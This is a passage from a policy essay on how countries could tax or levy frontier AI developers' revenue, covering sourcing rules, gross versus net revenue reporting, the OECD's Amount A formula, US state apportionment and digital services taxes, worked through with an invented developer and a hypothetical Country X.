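| Pillar One treaty | India in principle, possibly Ireland | India in principle, possibly Ireland | Report on where staff use the model, or a billing address |
| UK-style user test | United States | Ireland | The contract and the buyer's place of business |
| EU VAT | United States, outside EU VAT | Ireland, or India if bought for a branch there | The buyer's VAT number and the office it bought for |
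| Company accounts | United States or Ireland | Probably Ireland | Customer records and the company's own method |

India has all the users and would have to deal with most accidents, but only the treaty gives it a good claim to the developer's revenue. Place of use is the best match for a charge that pays for supervision, but it is also the hardest to check. A small country with three officials on the job might reasonably prefer to rely on the contract because it cannot verify a usage report.

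### Gross and net revenue

The bank's purchase also shows that the size of a sale can depend on how the developer reports it. The developer could record €10m as revenue and the cloud company's €2m as an expense (gross reporting), or record only the €8m it received (net reporting). Under accounting rules, the choice depends on whether the developer controls the service until it reaches the customer, and the law of the contract does not settle it. If the developer reports gross, it may treat the bank as its customer, so its accounts could place the sale in Ireland.

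Anthropic reports its revenue gross, before deducting the fees it pays to channel partners. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found that the company's prospectus records sales through cloud marketplaces this way. The prospectus, as quoted in Haranas (2026), *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, attributes most of the growth in sales, marketing and partnership expenses in the first half of 2026 to a $2.7bn increase in fees paid to channel partners. Subtracting the $2.7bn would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the half-year from $16.3bn to about $13.6bn.

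OpenAI reportedly does the opposite for certain sales through partners, recording only its own share. For this reason, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned that its annualised revenue figures for the two companies, more than $65bn for Anthropic and more than $40bn for OpenAI, are not comparable. No public filing confirms that OpenAI records sales this way. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* noted that OpenAI's audited figures for 2025, with revenue of $13.07bn, became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI's public offering was now expected in 2027.

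AI companies can record very different revenue from similar sales. When a customer spends $1 through a cloud partner, OpenAI records its share of about 20 cents and Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, by Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum. Anthropic regards itself as the provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the provider of models sold through Microsoft's cloud.

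Suppose customers in Country X spend €1bn through cloud companies on each of two rival models. One developer reports gross revenue of €1bn. The other reports only the 20 per cent it receives, €200m. A 2 per cent levy on reported revenue would cost the first developer €20m and the second €4m, although the two models may have the same number of users and need the same tests.

Part of that gap is real, because the second developer does receive only €200m. Country X could charge each developer 2 per cent of what final customers pay, but the second developer would then owe €20m, or 10 per cent of its receipts. It would be fairer to charge each company on the part it keeps. The second developer would pay €4m and its cloud company €16m, and Country X would collect the same €20m for each model. This requires the levy to cover cloud companies as well as developers, and the law to define revenue, since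 a levy on "revenue as reported" would let each company's accountants decide how much revenue the levy applies to.

### AI inside other products

Many people unknowingly use a frontier model through another company's software. Suppose a Swedish firm builds the invented developer's model into a travel app and sells the app to travellers in Country X. The treaty's rule for resellers does not apply, because the firm bought the model as an input to a different service. The firm counts as the developer's customer, so the developer's sale will normally belong to Sweden. Country X could charge the firm on its app sales, but it would get nothing from the developer.

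The result is different for physical products. If digital content is designed to go into a finished good, the treaty treats it as a component and assigns its revenue to the country of the good's final customer. If a Swedish carmaker installs the model in cars that it sells in Country X, the developer's revenue from those cars belongs to Country X. It is hard to see why revenue from a model in a dashboard should belong to the driver's country when revenue from the same model in a phone app belongs to the app maker's. The distinction between a reseller and a maker of a new product will also be difficult to apply to software, because a firm that adds its logo and a page of instructions to another company's chatbot could plausibly be either.

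Developers with other businesses sell bundles of their own. Suppose an office software package cost €24 a month until its maker added an AI assistant and raised the price to €30. The assistant costs €20 on its own. The treaty generally treats a bundle with a single price as one transaction. Splitting it would rarely change the result under the treaty, since both parts belong to the country where the customer uses them. But a levy on AI revenue alone requires a split. The AI part could be the €6 price increase, or nearly €14 if the company divides the €30 in proportion to the separate prices. The same problem arises in UK law when revenue comes from several kinds of digital service, and *Part 2 Digital services tax* requires a "just and reasonable" division without prescribing a formula. Country X would do better to prescribe a formula for AI, because the company sets all three prices.

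### Advertising and agents

Advertising would turn free users into a source of local revenue. Anthropic has no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in its prospectus that it plans any. If the invented developer showed advertisements to its two million free users in Country X, the treaty would assign that revenue to Country X, even if the advertiser was a German carmaker. The developer could locate viewers by their profile, their device's location or their IP address. VAT rules and company accounts would both usually assign the revenue to Germany, because the carmaker is the customer. A country with many free users and few large companies should therefore insist that advertising revenue be assigned by the viewer's location, whatever it decides for other sales.

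An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as comparing hotels and booking one. If the user pays only a subscription, the sale belongs to the user's country, even when the agent books a room abroad. But the developer might also take a commission. Suppose an agent books a €200 room in Portugal for someone in Country X, and the hotel pays the developer €20. The treaty's rule for online intermediaries would assign €10 to the buyer's country and €10 to Portugal, where the hotel provides the service. The treaty would also accept the location of the device that made the purchase as evidence of where the buyer is. When an agent makes the purchase, that device may be a server in a third country, so the developer would need the user's billing address instead.

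HMRC's *DST27000* explains that the British tax has separate rules for marketplaces because a marketplace may collect revenue from more than one user in the same transaction. In general, the whole commission counts as British if either the buyer or the seller is a UK user, and the company can claim relief for half if the other user's country has a similar tax. Where one marketplace deals with another, HMRC's *DST31200* advises looking through to the actual buyer and seller. The same approach would suit an AI agent that buys through another company's booking site. It is harder to apply when a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent and each runs on a different developer's model. Both developers might earn a fee from the same purchase, and each would know the location of only one side.

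### How local revenue can move on paper

Under a rule that follows the contract, a customer can move revenue to another country by signing there. If the developer's largest customers in Country X, paying €1bn in total, bought through sister companies abroad, Country X would lose €20m a year while its residents used the model as before. HMRC says it may challenge a purchase booked in another group company to avoid the tax if the benefit goes mainly to a UK business. But many multinationals buy all their software through one office for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch between where the invoice is sent and where the users are is weak evidence of tax avoidance.

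A rule based on place of use is harder to avoid, though the treaty's version has weak points. For a large customer, the developer may rely on the location named in the contract, which the two of them wrote together. A group might also split its purchases among several subsidiaries so that none counts as large and each can use its billing address. Companies could also try to avoid the rule by bundling, but if one of the main purposes of a single price was to manipulate how revenue is classified, the treaty requires the company to treat every item in the bundle as a separate sale.

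Transfer prices, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, move profit between subsidiaries, but they cannot move local revenue if the law counts only payments from outside customers. They matter a great deal if the law instead charges the local subsidiary's revenue. The developer's sales subsidiary in Country X receives only its costs plus 8 per cent, €86.4m a year, so a 2 per cent charge on its revenue would raise about €1.7m instead of €60m.

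Prices between developers and cloud companies are harder to handle because the two are independent but do a lot of business with each other. A developer could sell model access cheaply to a cloud company for resale in Country X and receive cheaper computing power in return. The developer's recorded local revenue and its costs would both fall, leaving its profit unchanged, and Country X's authorities would see only a generous discount. Charging the cloud company on its own share of the sale removes most of the incentive, since the revenue missing from the developer's books would appear on the cloud company's.

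### What a regulator could demand, and what it costs in privacy

The most useful document would be a table of the developer's revenue by country that adds up to the worldwide revenue in its audited accounts. If each country sees only its own line, the developer can tell Ireland that the bank's purchase belongs to India and tell India that it belongs to Ireland. A full table makes that much harder, which is why the treaty would have required a common set of documents and exchange of information among governments. A country acting alone can demand the table as a condition of its levy, though it may have trouble checking the lines for other countries.

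Country X could also ask for the method behind the table and details of the largest accounts: who signed, where the invoice went, and where the customer reports using the model. The developer may not have this information for sales through cloud companies. Those companies also compete with the developer, so they have good reason not to give it their customer lists. They could instead report totals directly to the regulator, naming the developer but not the customers.

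None of this requires a government to see who used a model or what they asked it. A developer can record the country of each request, add up the requests at the end of the month and delete the IP addresses. For seats, it can report that 2,000 of the bank's users were in India without naming them. VAT is more intrusive because the seller needs evidence for each consumer, and sellers that use the EU's single VAT registration have to keep their records for ten years. A levy on the developer's total sales doesn't need such detailed evidence, and an official could check the totals using a small sample.

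To catch users who disguise their location, developers would have to track users more closely, comparing IP addresses, card details and device locations and keeping the results long enough for an audit. Some of these people are avoiding a higher price, but others are hiding from their own governments, which might demand the same records. Country X should accept the loss of levy revenue from users it cannot identify. If 2 per cent of the developer's €3bn in Country X came from users who appeared to be elsewhere, the levy would lose €1.2m out of €60m.

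## Sharing profit by formula: Pillar One and its alternatives

Once sourcing rules have assigned €3bn of the invented developer's €60bn revenue to Country X, the government can charge that €3bn directly, or it can use its 5 per cent share to claim part of the developer's worldwide profit. Under the second option, neither side has to argue over how much a small sales office earned. But the developer's home country has to accept the formula, or it will keep taxing the same profit in full.

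Governments came closest to such a formula with Amount A, the profit-sharing part of the stalled Pillar One deal. American states have used a different kind of formula for about a century to divide company profits among themselves.

### The Amount A formula

The treaty text that the OECD published in 2023 covers a corporate group if its yearly revenue exceeds €20bn and its pre-tax profit exceeds 10 per cent of revenue. Profit up to 10 per cent of revenue stays where existing rules tax it. Market countries share a quarter of anything above that, in proportion to their local revenue:

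Country X's share = 25% × (P − 10% × R) × r ÷ R

Here P is the group's profit, R its worldwide revenue and r its revenue in Country X. In the good year the developer makes a profit of €12bn, which is €6bn more than 10 per cent of its revenue. A quarter of the excess is €1.5bn, and Country X's 5 per cent of that is €75m. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, Country X collects €18.75m. It collects nothing in the loss year, and would collect nothing in any other year when the profit was below €6bn.

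The €18.75m is about 0.6 per cent of what customers in Country X pay the developer. For Amount A to match the €60m that a 2 per cent charge on local sales would raise, the developer would need a profit margin of 42 per cent.

A country can claim a share only if the group's local revenue reaches €1m, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40bn. Almost any country with paying customers could meet these thresholds, but the smallest would gain little. A country with €1m of the developer's sales could tax €25,000 of profit in the good year, which would raise €6,250.

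Amount A could at least be collected cheaply. According to the OECD factsheets, a group files one worldwide tax return, normally with the tax authority of its parent company's country. That authority passes the return on, and one company in the group pays every market country. The rules are long because so many tax authorities have to be able to apply them in the same way. OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* puts the treaty at more than 200 pages and its explanatory notes at more than 600.

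### Losses, newcomers and profit already taxed

Past losses reduce the profit that the formula divides. Suppose the developer has been subject to Amount A for years, then loses €5bn in one year and earns €12bn in the next. Subtracting the loss leaves €7bn, only €1bn more than 10 per cent of the developer's revenue. Country X's tax falls from €18.75m to about €3.1m. If the loss had been €6bn, Country X would collect nothing.

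A group that was outside Amount A in both of the previous two years must pass further tests to enter. Its margin must have exceeded 10 per cent in at least two of the previous four years, and its total profit over the current year and the previous four must exceed 10 per cent of its total revenue for that period. An established developer that has never qualified might have revenue of €60bn a year and alternate between a profit of €12bn and a loss of €5bn. Over five years, three of them good, it would earn €26bn on revenue of €300bn. Its margin would be 8.7 per cent, so market countries would get nothing even in the good years.

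Country X may already tax some of the group's profit through a local subsidiary, and the treaty has an offset to stop it taxing the same excess profit twice. The offset applies only if the group's profit in the country is at least €50m. The developer's sales subsidiary makes a profit of €6.4m, so Country X could tax both that profit and its €75m share.

Suppose instead that the group made a €200m profit in Country X with few staff and little equipment there. The treaty would treat 3 per cent of local sales, or €90m, as a normal return and the other €110m as excess that Country X already taxes. Because the group has so little payroll and equipment there relative to sales, the treaty would subtract 90 per cent of that excess, €99m, from the €75m Amount A share, reducing it to zero. Where the group has more substantial operations, the offset is 35 per cent, or 25 per cent in poorer countries.

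Withholding taxes on payments to the group also count towards the offset, after they are converted into an equivalent amount of profit. A country that taxes its customers' payments to a foreign developer as royalties could therefore receive less from Amount A. In the treaty's footnotes, Brazil, Colombia and India objected to this and to several other parts of the offset.

### What the home country gives up

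The home country also counts as a market. Suppose the developer makes 65 per cent of its sales there, close to Anthropic's proportion in 2025. The formula gives the home country €975m of the €1.5bn, but the offset cancels this because the home country already taxes far more of the developer's profit. Only the remaining €525m is reallocated, to foreign markets.

The treaty then requires one or more countries to stop taxing that €525m, starting with those where the group's profit is highest relative to its payroll and equipment. For this developer, that means the home country. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the American federal rate, it would give up about €110m in tax.

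If the home country stays out of the Amount A treaty, a market country that has an ordinary tax treaty with the home country must reduce its claim by the fraction of double tax relief that the home country would have owed. If the home country would have owed all of it, the market country gets nothing. For the first two years after Amount A takes effect, the same reduction applies even where no tax treaty exists. Countries that brought Amount A into force without the United States would therefore have raised little from American AI developers. Nigeria, which has no income tax treaty with the United States, could have collected after the two years, but most large markets could not have.

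Market countries would also have had to give up their digital services taxes. The OECD overview says that parties must withdraw these taxes for every company, not only those that Amount A covers. The ban also covers similar measures that depend on where customers or users are, apply only to foreign businesses and fall outside tax treaties. A levy on foreign developers' AI revenue could well meet all three conditions. Country X might then have given up €60m every year in return for €18.75m in good years.

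### Would any frontier developer qualify?

Anthropic would not be covered by Pillar One's profit-sharing formula. Its revenue was far below €20bn in 2025. It passed that level in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss over the same period.

Even a very profitable 2027 would probably not bring Anthropic into Amount A. The company would first need two years with margins above 10 per cent, and it is very unlikely to have had one before 2027. If 2027 and 2028 were the first two, it could enter in 2029 at the earliest. It would also have to pass the five-year test, which would then include its losses from 2025 and 2026. Up to September 2026, those losses come to a little over $9bn on operating results and about $146bn on net results, which include paper losses on convertible notes. The treaty adjusts profit for certain changes in the value of shareholdings and assets, but it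 is unclear whether this would remove losses on a company's own notes.

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was also below the threshold, and after years of heavy losses it would face the same wait. The developers that would qualify belong to older, much larger businesses. Alphabet and Meta have revenues many times the threshold and margins well above 10 per cent, mainly because of advertising. Amount A tests each group as a whole, so it would divide their profit by total sales, including loss-making AI sales.

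Two identical AI subscriptions could produce different amounts of tax for Country X under Amount A. If Google sells one, the sale increases Country X's share of a very profitable group's profit. If Anthropic sells the other, Country X receives nothing. This makes some sense for a tax on profit, since Google's group has profit to share and Anthropic does not, but it would be hard to defend as a way of paying for the supervision of both models.

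### How American states divide profit

Amount A divides only a small part of a group's profit and leaves the rest under existing rules, whereas formulary apportionment, as American states practise it, divides all the profit it covers. In 1957 the commissioners who draft uniform state laws wrote a model statute that averages a state's shares of the company's sales, payroll and property. If a state has 6 per cent of the sales, 3 per cent of the payroll and none of the property, it taxes 3 per cent of the profit.

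Many states later gave sales more weight, and most of those with a corporate income tax now use sales alone for most companies. They made the change because, under the three-factor formula, a company that moves staff or buildings into a state pays more tax there. A state that drops payroll and property removes this penalty for local employers and raises more of its tax from companies that sell into the state from elsewhere.

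Countries could divide the invented developer's €12bn in either way. Suppose it does nearly all its research at home and has a third of its property, mostly computers, in another country that hosts its data centres.

| | Sales | Payroll | Property | Profit under three factors | Profit under sales alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 65% | 90% | 60% | €8.6bn | €7.8bn |
| Data-centre host | 1% | 1% | 34% | €1.44bn | €0.12bn |
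| Country X | 5% | 1% | 0% | €0.24bn | €0.6bn |
| All other countries | 29% | 8% | 6% | €1.72bn | €3.48bn |

At a 25 per cent tax rate, Country X would collect €18.75m under Amount A, €60m under three factors and €150m under sales alone. Moving from three factors to sales alone, the data-centre host would lose almost all the tax it would collect under three factors. The home country would lose less than one might expect, because it has most of the customers as well as most of the researchers.

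The host country's share depends heavily on who owns the computers. The 1957 model counts property that a company owns or rents, and values rented property at eight times the yearly rent. If the developer buys computing as a service, it may have no property in the host country. Only physical property counts, so the trained AI model, probably the developer's most valuable possession, has no effect on the result.

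Including payroll in the formula could also discourage developers from hiring in market countries. If the developer moved 3 per cent of its worldwide payroll to Country X, the country's share under the three-factor formula would rise by one percentage point. The developer would owe an extra €30m a year in tax, which it might well avoid by hiring elsewhere. A country that wants both AI research and AI revenue therefore has a good reason to prefer a formula based on sales.

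But a sales formula needs the right rule for deciding where a sale belongs. The 1957 model assigned revenue from services to the state where the company did most of the work, measured by cost. That rule would have assigned nearly all of the developer's sales to its home country. Many states have since switched to assigning revenue by the customer's location, so they face the same questions about cloud companies, billing addresses and scattered users as any other market.

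US states have also used formulas that don't match. If the home country used three factors and every other country used sales alone, together they would tax 107 per cent of the developer's profit. If the home country used sales alone and the others used three factors, no country would tax the last €800m. Moorman, an Illinois animal-feed manufacturer, complained of this kind of overlap when Iowa used sales alone and Illinois used three factors. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld Iowa's formula and declined to make all states use the same one.

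The court later let California apply its formula to the worldwide profit of multinational groups, including foreign-owned ones. Foreign governments objected strongly, and in the 1980s California began letting companies choose a version that leaves out most of their foreign operations. Country X would have less freedom than California did, because its tax treaties would usually prevent it from using such a formula. Neither formula would raise any money in the bad year.

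### Why Amount A failed

Governments spent years working on how to tax digital business before they had a formula. *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by former OECD official Jefferson VanderWolk, recounts the history. In 2013, the OECD set out to identify the difficulties that digital business caused for tax rules. In 2015, the OECD concluded that separating the digital economy from the rest of the economy would be difficult, if not impossible. Another report in 2018 found no consensus on whether the rules needed to change.

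The plan that more than 130 countries endorsed in October 2021 covered very large, profitable groups in nearly every industry, as the new American administration had urged, so it did not have to define what counts as digital. Amount A could therefore apply to an AI developer without mentioning AI. VanderWolk thinks the broader scope left it unclear how the plan answered the original complaint about digital companies.

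The treaty text followed in October 2023. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 30 states, including the home countries of at least 60 per cent of the groups it was likely to cover. The treaty measures this share in points, and ratifying states need 600 out of about 1,000. *A&M Tax Policy Insights* (2026), from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, notes that the United States alone has more than 400, so all the other countries together could not reach 600.

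American ratification was always doubtful, since a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Bunn and Bray, in *The Latest on the Global Tax Agreement*, cite an estimate by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that Amount A would cost the United States $1.4bn of revenue in one year. The committee expected American multinationals to generate about 70 per cent of the profit that Amount A would reallocate. The loss was tiny relative to the federal budget, but ratification would have required senators to vote to send American tax revenue abroad.

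Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for a final agreement. A truce between the United States and several countries with digital services taxes also lapsed. President Trump withdrew American support for the deal when he returned to office in January 2025, which effectively ended the negotiations. Rebecca Burch, a senior official at the US Treasury, has since said that the original Amount A "was never going to pass in the United States".

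### The talks in 2026

The Inclusive Framework, the OECD group of more than 140 countries that negotiated the two pillars, returned to digital taxation in 2026 after settling a dispute over Pillar Two, the minimum tax on multinationals. *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the new talks as a fresh exercise rather than an attempt to revive the Amount A treaty.

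US Treasury officials said in February that Pillar One was "dead". According to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), Burch told a European audience in March that discussion should not resume on that framework, and that rushing into a revised version would put American support at risk. EY also reported that in June Ken Kies, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, ruled out restarting the negotiation where it had left off.

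Burch wants countries to look at the evidence before they decide whether existing rules are inadequate. According to EY, she also said in June that bringing AI into the talks now would be a mistake because it would slow work on current issues. A general formula like Amount A would cover AI developers even if the talks leave AI out. If the talks instead produce a narrower rule for online advertising or marketplaces, leaving AI out could mean another long negotiation just as AI revenue becomes large enough to matter.

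In May the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, said they expected countries to reach a common view of the problems facing international tax rules before the year was out, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). The OECD is to report on the Inclusive Framework's progress, but no report seems to have appeared as of 5 December 2026. By the end of October the member countries had asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Even a report published on time would probably describe the problem and propose further work, and it is very unlikely to contain a formula that Country X could use.

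Developing countries are also negotiating at the United Nations. Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, reported in September in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that the leaders of the talks had published formal drafts of three binding agreements, with about a year left before their deadline. One deals with taxing services that companies provide across borders.

Countries disagreed widely at the February session, according to Alvarez & Marsal's account. The African Group and other developing countries favoured letting the customer's country tax foreign providers that have no physical presence there, preferably through a simple withholding tax on payments. Several developed countries wanted to keep to existing tax treaties. The United Arab Emirates' delegate argued that paying for a service does not by itself give a country the right to tax it.

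A withholding tax would bring in money for Country X even when the developer makes a loss. But the United States left the UN talks in February 2025, and an agreement among other countries cannot change an American tax treaty. Market countries that want money from American developers sooner have mostly turned to digital services taxes.

### A progressive global corporate tax

*A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic effects of advanced AI, proposes building on both pillars. It responds to the fear that AI will replace much paid work. Governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, and if that income went to the owners of AI companies instead, it would be taxed more lightly, and often by another country. By the Trust's figures, Google already pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States, but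 earns less than half of its revenue there.

Under the proposal, market countries' share of excess profit would rise over time from 25 per cent to 30, 40 or 50 per cent. The minimum tax rate would rise from 15 per cent to perhaps 25 per cent, which is higher than many countries' ordinary rate. The largest and most profitable groups would then pay the highest rates, while each government could set lower ones for smaller companies. The Trust roughly estimates that a 25 per cent minimum would raise at least $400bn a year worldwide.

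A 50 per cent share would double Country X's tax on the invented developer in the good year to €37.5m and the home country's loss to about €220m. The Trust's argument that the change would affect only which countries receive the tax, and not the total collected, holds only where tax rates are equal. The argument would not reassure a home country in any case, since the American objection to Amount A was that other countries would receive the revenue.

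The higher minimum rate should be easier for a home country to accept, because the home country would receive most of the money. If it taxed the developer's €12bn at 21 per cent, a 25 per cent minimum would raise up to €480m more. Pillar Two lets the country where a company reports its profit collect the top-up first. Other rules let other countries collect it if that country does not, but the settlement with the United States at the start of 2026 exempts American groups from those rules. Country X could still apply a domestic minimum tax to the local subsidiary. If its ordinary rate were 20 per cent, a 25 per cent minimum would raise another €320,000 a year on the subsidiary's €6.4m profit.

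VanderWolk complained that the Amount A negotiators never agreed on the problem they were trying to solve. The Trust does have a stated problem to solve, which is the loss of tax revenue as income moves from workers to a few very profitable companies. But that loss is a forecast, and the US Treasury has asked for evidence that today's rules fail. The accounts of the independent AI developers provide little evidence so far, since Anthropic has grown very fast but has not yet earned the kind of profit the proposal is meant to tax.

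The Trust admits that tax experts who have worked on the OECD talks will be deeply sceptical. It replies that the plan is for the long term, that American politics can change within four years, and that upheavals make unlikely ideas possible. Its examples include the Bretton Woods monetary system and direct payments to citizens during the Covid pandemic. Neither is a close parallel, because the United States largely designed Bretton Woods and governments made the Covid payments to their own citizens.

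If AI became as profitable as the Trust expects, market countries would have much more reason to want a share of profit. Suppose the invented developer's profit doubled to €24bn on the same revenue. With a 50 per cent share, Country X would collect €112.5m, nearly twice what a 2 per cent charge on local sales would raise. The home country would give up about €660m of tax a year, so it would also have more reason to refuse.

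## Taxing local sales: digital services taxes and levies on AI revenue

A 3 per cent tax on the invented developer's €3bn of sales in Country X raises €90m both in the year when the developer makes a profit of €12bn and in the year when it makes a loss. This steady revenue is much of the reason digital services taxes appeal to governments that did not want to wait for Pillar One.

However, the existing taxes would collect very little of the €90m because they were designed for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. A country that wants to tax AI sales has to extend one of these taxes or write a new one.

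### How a digital services tax works

A digital services tax has a list of services, two revenue thresholds and a rate. The British tax covers social media services, internet search engines and online marketplaces. According to HMRC's *Overview of DST Liability*, a group is subject to the tax if those services bring in more than £500m a year worldwide and more than £25m of that comes from UK users. The first £25m from UK users is exempt, and the rate on the rest is 2 per cent.

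Only revenue from the listed services counts towards the £500m threshold. If the invented developer earned £400m a year from an AI search engine and the rest of its €60bn from services that aren't listed, it would owe nothing, even if half of its search customers were British.

France charges 3 per cent on what platforms earn by connecting users, and on what companies earn from targeted advertising or from selling users' data to advertisers. Its thresholds are €750m worldwide and €25m in France. Austria taxes only online advertising, at 5 per cent. Its thresholds are the same size, but the worldwide threshold counts all of a group's sales, so a company as large as the invented developer would exceed it even if it sold no advertising.

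HM Treasury's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) puts receipts from the British tax at £380m in 2021–22, £576m in 2022–23, £678m in 2023–24 and £808m in 2024–25. The tax rate is 2 per cent, so the 2024–25 receipts imply roughly £40bn of taxed sales. The French tax raised about €750m in 2024, and the Austrian tax raised a little over €100m in 2023.

Smaller and poorer markets can expect to raise much less. Kenya charged 1.5 per cent of sales from 2021 until the end of 2024. Its replacement tax treats 10 per cent of a foreign company's Kenyan turnover as profit and takes 30 per cent of that, which comes to 3 per cent of turnover. A developer with €10m of annual sales in Kenya would have owed €150,000 a year under the old tax and would owe €300,000 under the new one. Either sum might pay for a few specialists, but not for a laboratory that tests frontier models.

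### Do these taxes cover AI?

British law does not define a search engine. HMRC's *Search Engines* uses the ordinary meaning of an online service whose core purpose is to let people search the internet for webpages or information. People use a general chatbot to write letters, fix code and talk through problems as well as to look things up, so the tax probably does not cover subscriptions to one.

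An AI search engine that reads live webpages and writes an answer from them fits HMRC's description of a search engine much better. It returns a paragraph instead of a list of links, but the description allows results to be "other information". There is even less doubt when a company like Google places an AI answer above its ordinary search results, because the answer is part of a search engine whose advertising revenue is already subject to the tax.

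A developer could probably affect the outcome by how it designs its products. HMRC's *Digital Services Activities* requires a group to test each online service separately. If the invented developer sold web search as a separate app, the app's revenue could be taxable. If it built the same search function into its chatbot, it could argue that the chatbot was a single service whose core purpose was not search.

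Metered access is mostly outside the British tax too, except for search. When a website's search box runs on another company's technology, HMRC's *Underlying Technology* would typically treat that company as the provider of the search engine, because it does the searching. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model searches the web for a travel site could be the taxable provider. But if the model searches only the travel site's own pages, the service is excluded under HMRC's *Treatment of Internal Search Engines*.

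The other two British categories, social media services and online marketplaces, matter less for now. The *Digital services tax* (2020) provisions require a social media service to promote interaction between users, and a conversation with a model involves only one user. A feed where people post and discuss pictures they made with the model could qualify. A shop where users sell each other customised chatbots could count as an online marketplace, since the test in HMRC's *Online Marketplace* is whether a service connects people who want something with people willing to provide it.

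| Product | United Kingdom | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Probably not taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| AI search answer with advertising | Taxed if search is the service's core purpose | Taxed if the advertising is targeted | Taxed |
| Metered model access | Not taxed, unless the developer runs a web search for the customer | Not taxed | Not taxed |

The invented developer earns its €3bn in Country X from subscriptions and metered access, so copying any of these three taxes would raise almost nothing. In September 2026 more than twenty British campaign groups asked their government to extend its digital services tax to AI companies. The letter, Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), argues that this would capture some of the value of AI for British citizens and workers. It also lists Italy and Malaysia as having widened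 or raised their taxes, though Canada and India have dropped theirs under American pressure.

The letter does not define an AI company, which is a serious gap because the term could cover both a frontier developer and a bank that sells an AI budgeting tool. Faivre and Cen also consider "AI-ness" hard to define for tax purposes. Country X could avoid most of this difficulty by adding one item to the list of services: paid access to a general-purpose AI model, whether charged by subscription or by usage. It could take the definition of such a model from its safety law, and high thresholds would exclude nearly every company except large developers and the cloud companies that resell their models.

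### Loss-making developers and thin margins

The developers that governments most want to tax often make no taxable profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American university policy centre, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax even in the United States, their home country, because they are not profitable. A developer may be making a loss because it is spending heavily on its next model, even while millions of people use its current model and regulators have to supervise that model.

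Revenue is also harder to disguise than profit, since payments within a group do not change what its customers paid. The Treasury's review reports that HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud in the first five years of the British tax. Setting up the tax cost £6.3m, and receipts for 2021–22 were almost 40 per cent above the original forecast. HMRC was judging its own work, and the taxpayers were a small group of very large companies, but these are still good results for a new tax.

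Economists object that the same rate takes very different shares of profit from different businesses. In the good year the developer makes a profit of 20 cents on each euro of sales, so a 3 per cent tax takes 15 per cent of the profit it earns from customers in Country X. A local firm that resells the model would lose three-quarters of its profit if its margin were 4 per cent, and all of it if its margin were 3 per cent.

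Britain softened this effect with an alternative charge for services whose operating margin is below 2.5 per cent. A service with a margin of 1 per cent can choose to pay 0.8 per cent of its revenue instead of 2 per cent, and one that makes a loss can choose to pay nothing. This relief is sensible for a struggling marketplace, but it would defeat the purpose of a tax on AI developers. Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so it would probably have owed nothing under an AI tax with this relief. Country X cannot offer the relief to developers if it wants to collect its €90m in the bad year.

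A levy could also protect resellers by letting them subtract what they pay the developer from their taxable sales. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company €10m, of which the developer receives €8m. If both companies owe 3 per cent of their sales, the total tax is €540,000, or 5.4 per cent of what the bank pays, because the developer's €8m is taxed twice. With the deduction, the total falls to €300,000. The British digital services tax offers little relief of this kind, and the Treasury accepts that taxing several points in a supply chain could push up prices further.

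### Who ends up paying

A company that owes a digital services tax can accept a lower profit or raise its prices. Google openly raised its prices by adding a fee equal to the tax rate, 2 per cent for advertisements shown in Britain and 5 per cent for those shown in Austria. The Treasury's review also found that some groups had changed their prices to pass on part of the cost.

The fees alone do not show who bears the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, and an advertiser who expects a 2 per cent fee can bid 2 per cent less. If all advertisers did so, Google would bear the whole tax even though the fee appears on the advertiser's bill. Finding out who bears it would require comparing how prices for the same kind of advertisement changed after the tax with how they changed in a similar country without one.

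The Treasury instead looked at whether the taxed markets had kept growing. They had, with spending on online advertising in Britain growing by 41 per cent in 2021 to £23.5bn and passing £35bn in 2024. The Treasury admits in its review that this is not conclusive. It is weak evidence on who pays the tax, because the market could grow whether advertisers paid all of it or none. It does suggest that a 2 per cent tax did no obvious damage to the market.

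There is less evidence for AI, since these taxes do not yet cover most AI sales. To keep €20 from a subscription after a 3 per cent levy, the developer would have to charge €20.62. How much of the extra 62 cents it could charge depends on what customers can switch to. If all the leading developers owed the levy, each could raise prices with little risk of losing customers to the others. They would find it harder to raise prices for customers who could run a free open model or buy from a developer too small to owe the levy.

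If customers do end up paying, the levy resembles a small VAT, except that businesses could not reclaim it as they usually can with VAT. A hospital or an engineering firm in Country X would pay more for a tool that makes its staff more productive, and might pass that cost on. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Future tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, that a tax on AI should distinguish final services from productive investment. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) If consumers accounted for a fifth of the developer's sales in Country X, following that advice by taxing only those sales would reduce the revenue from a 3 per cent levy from €90m to €18m.

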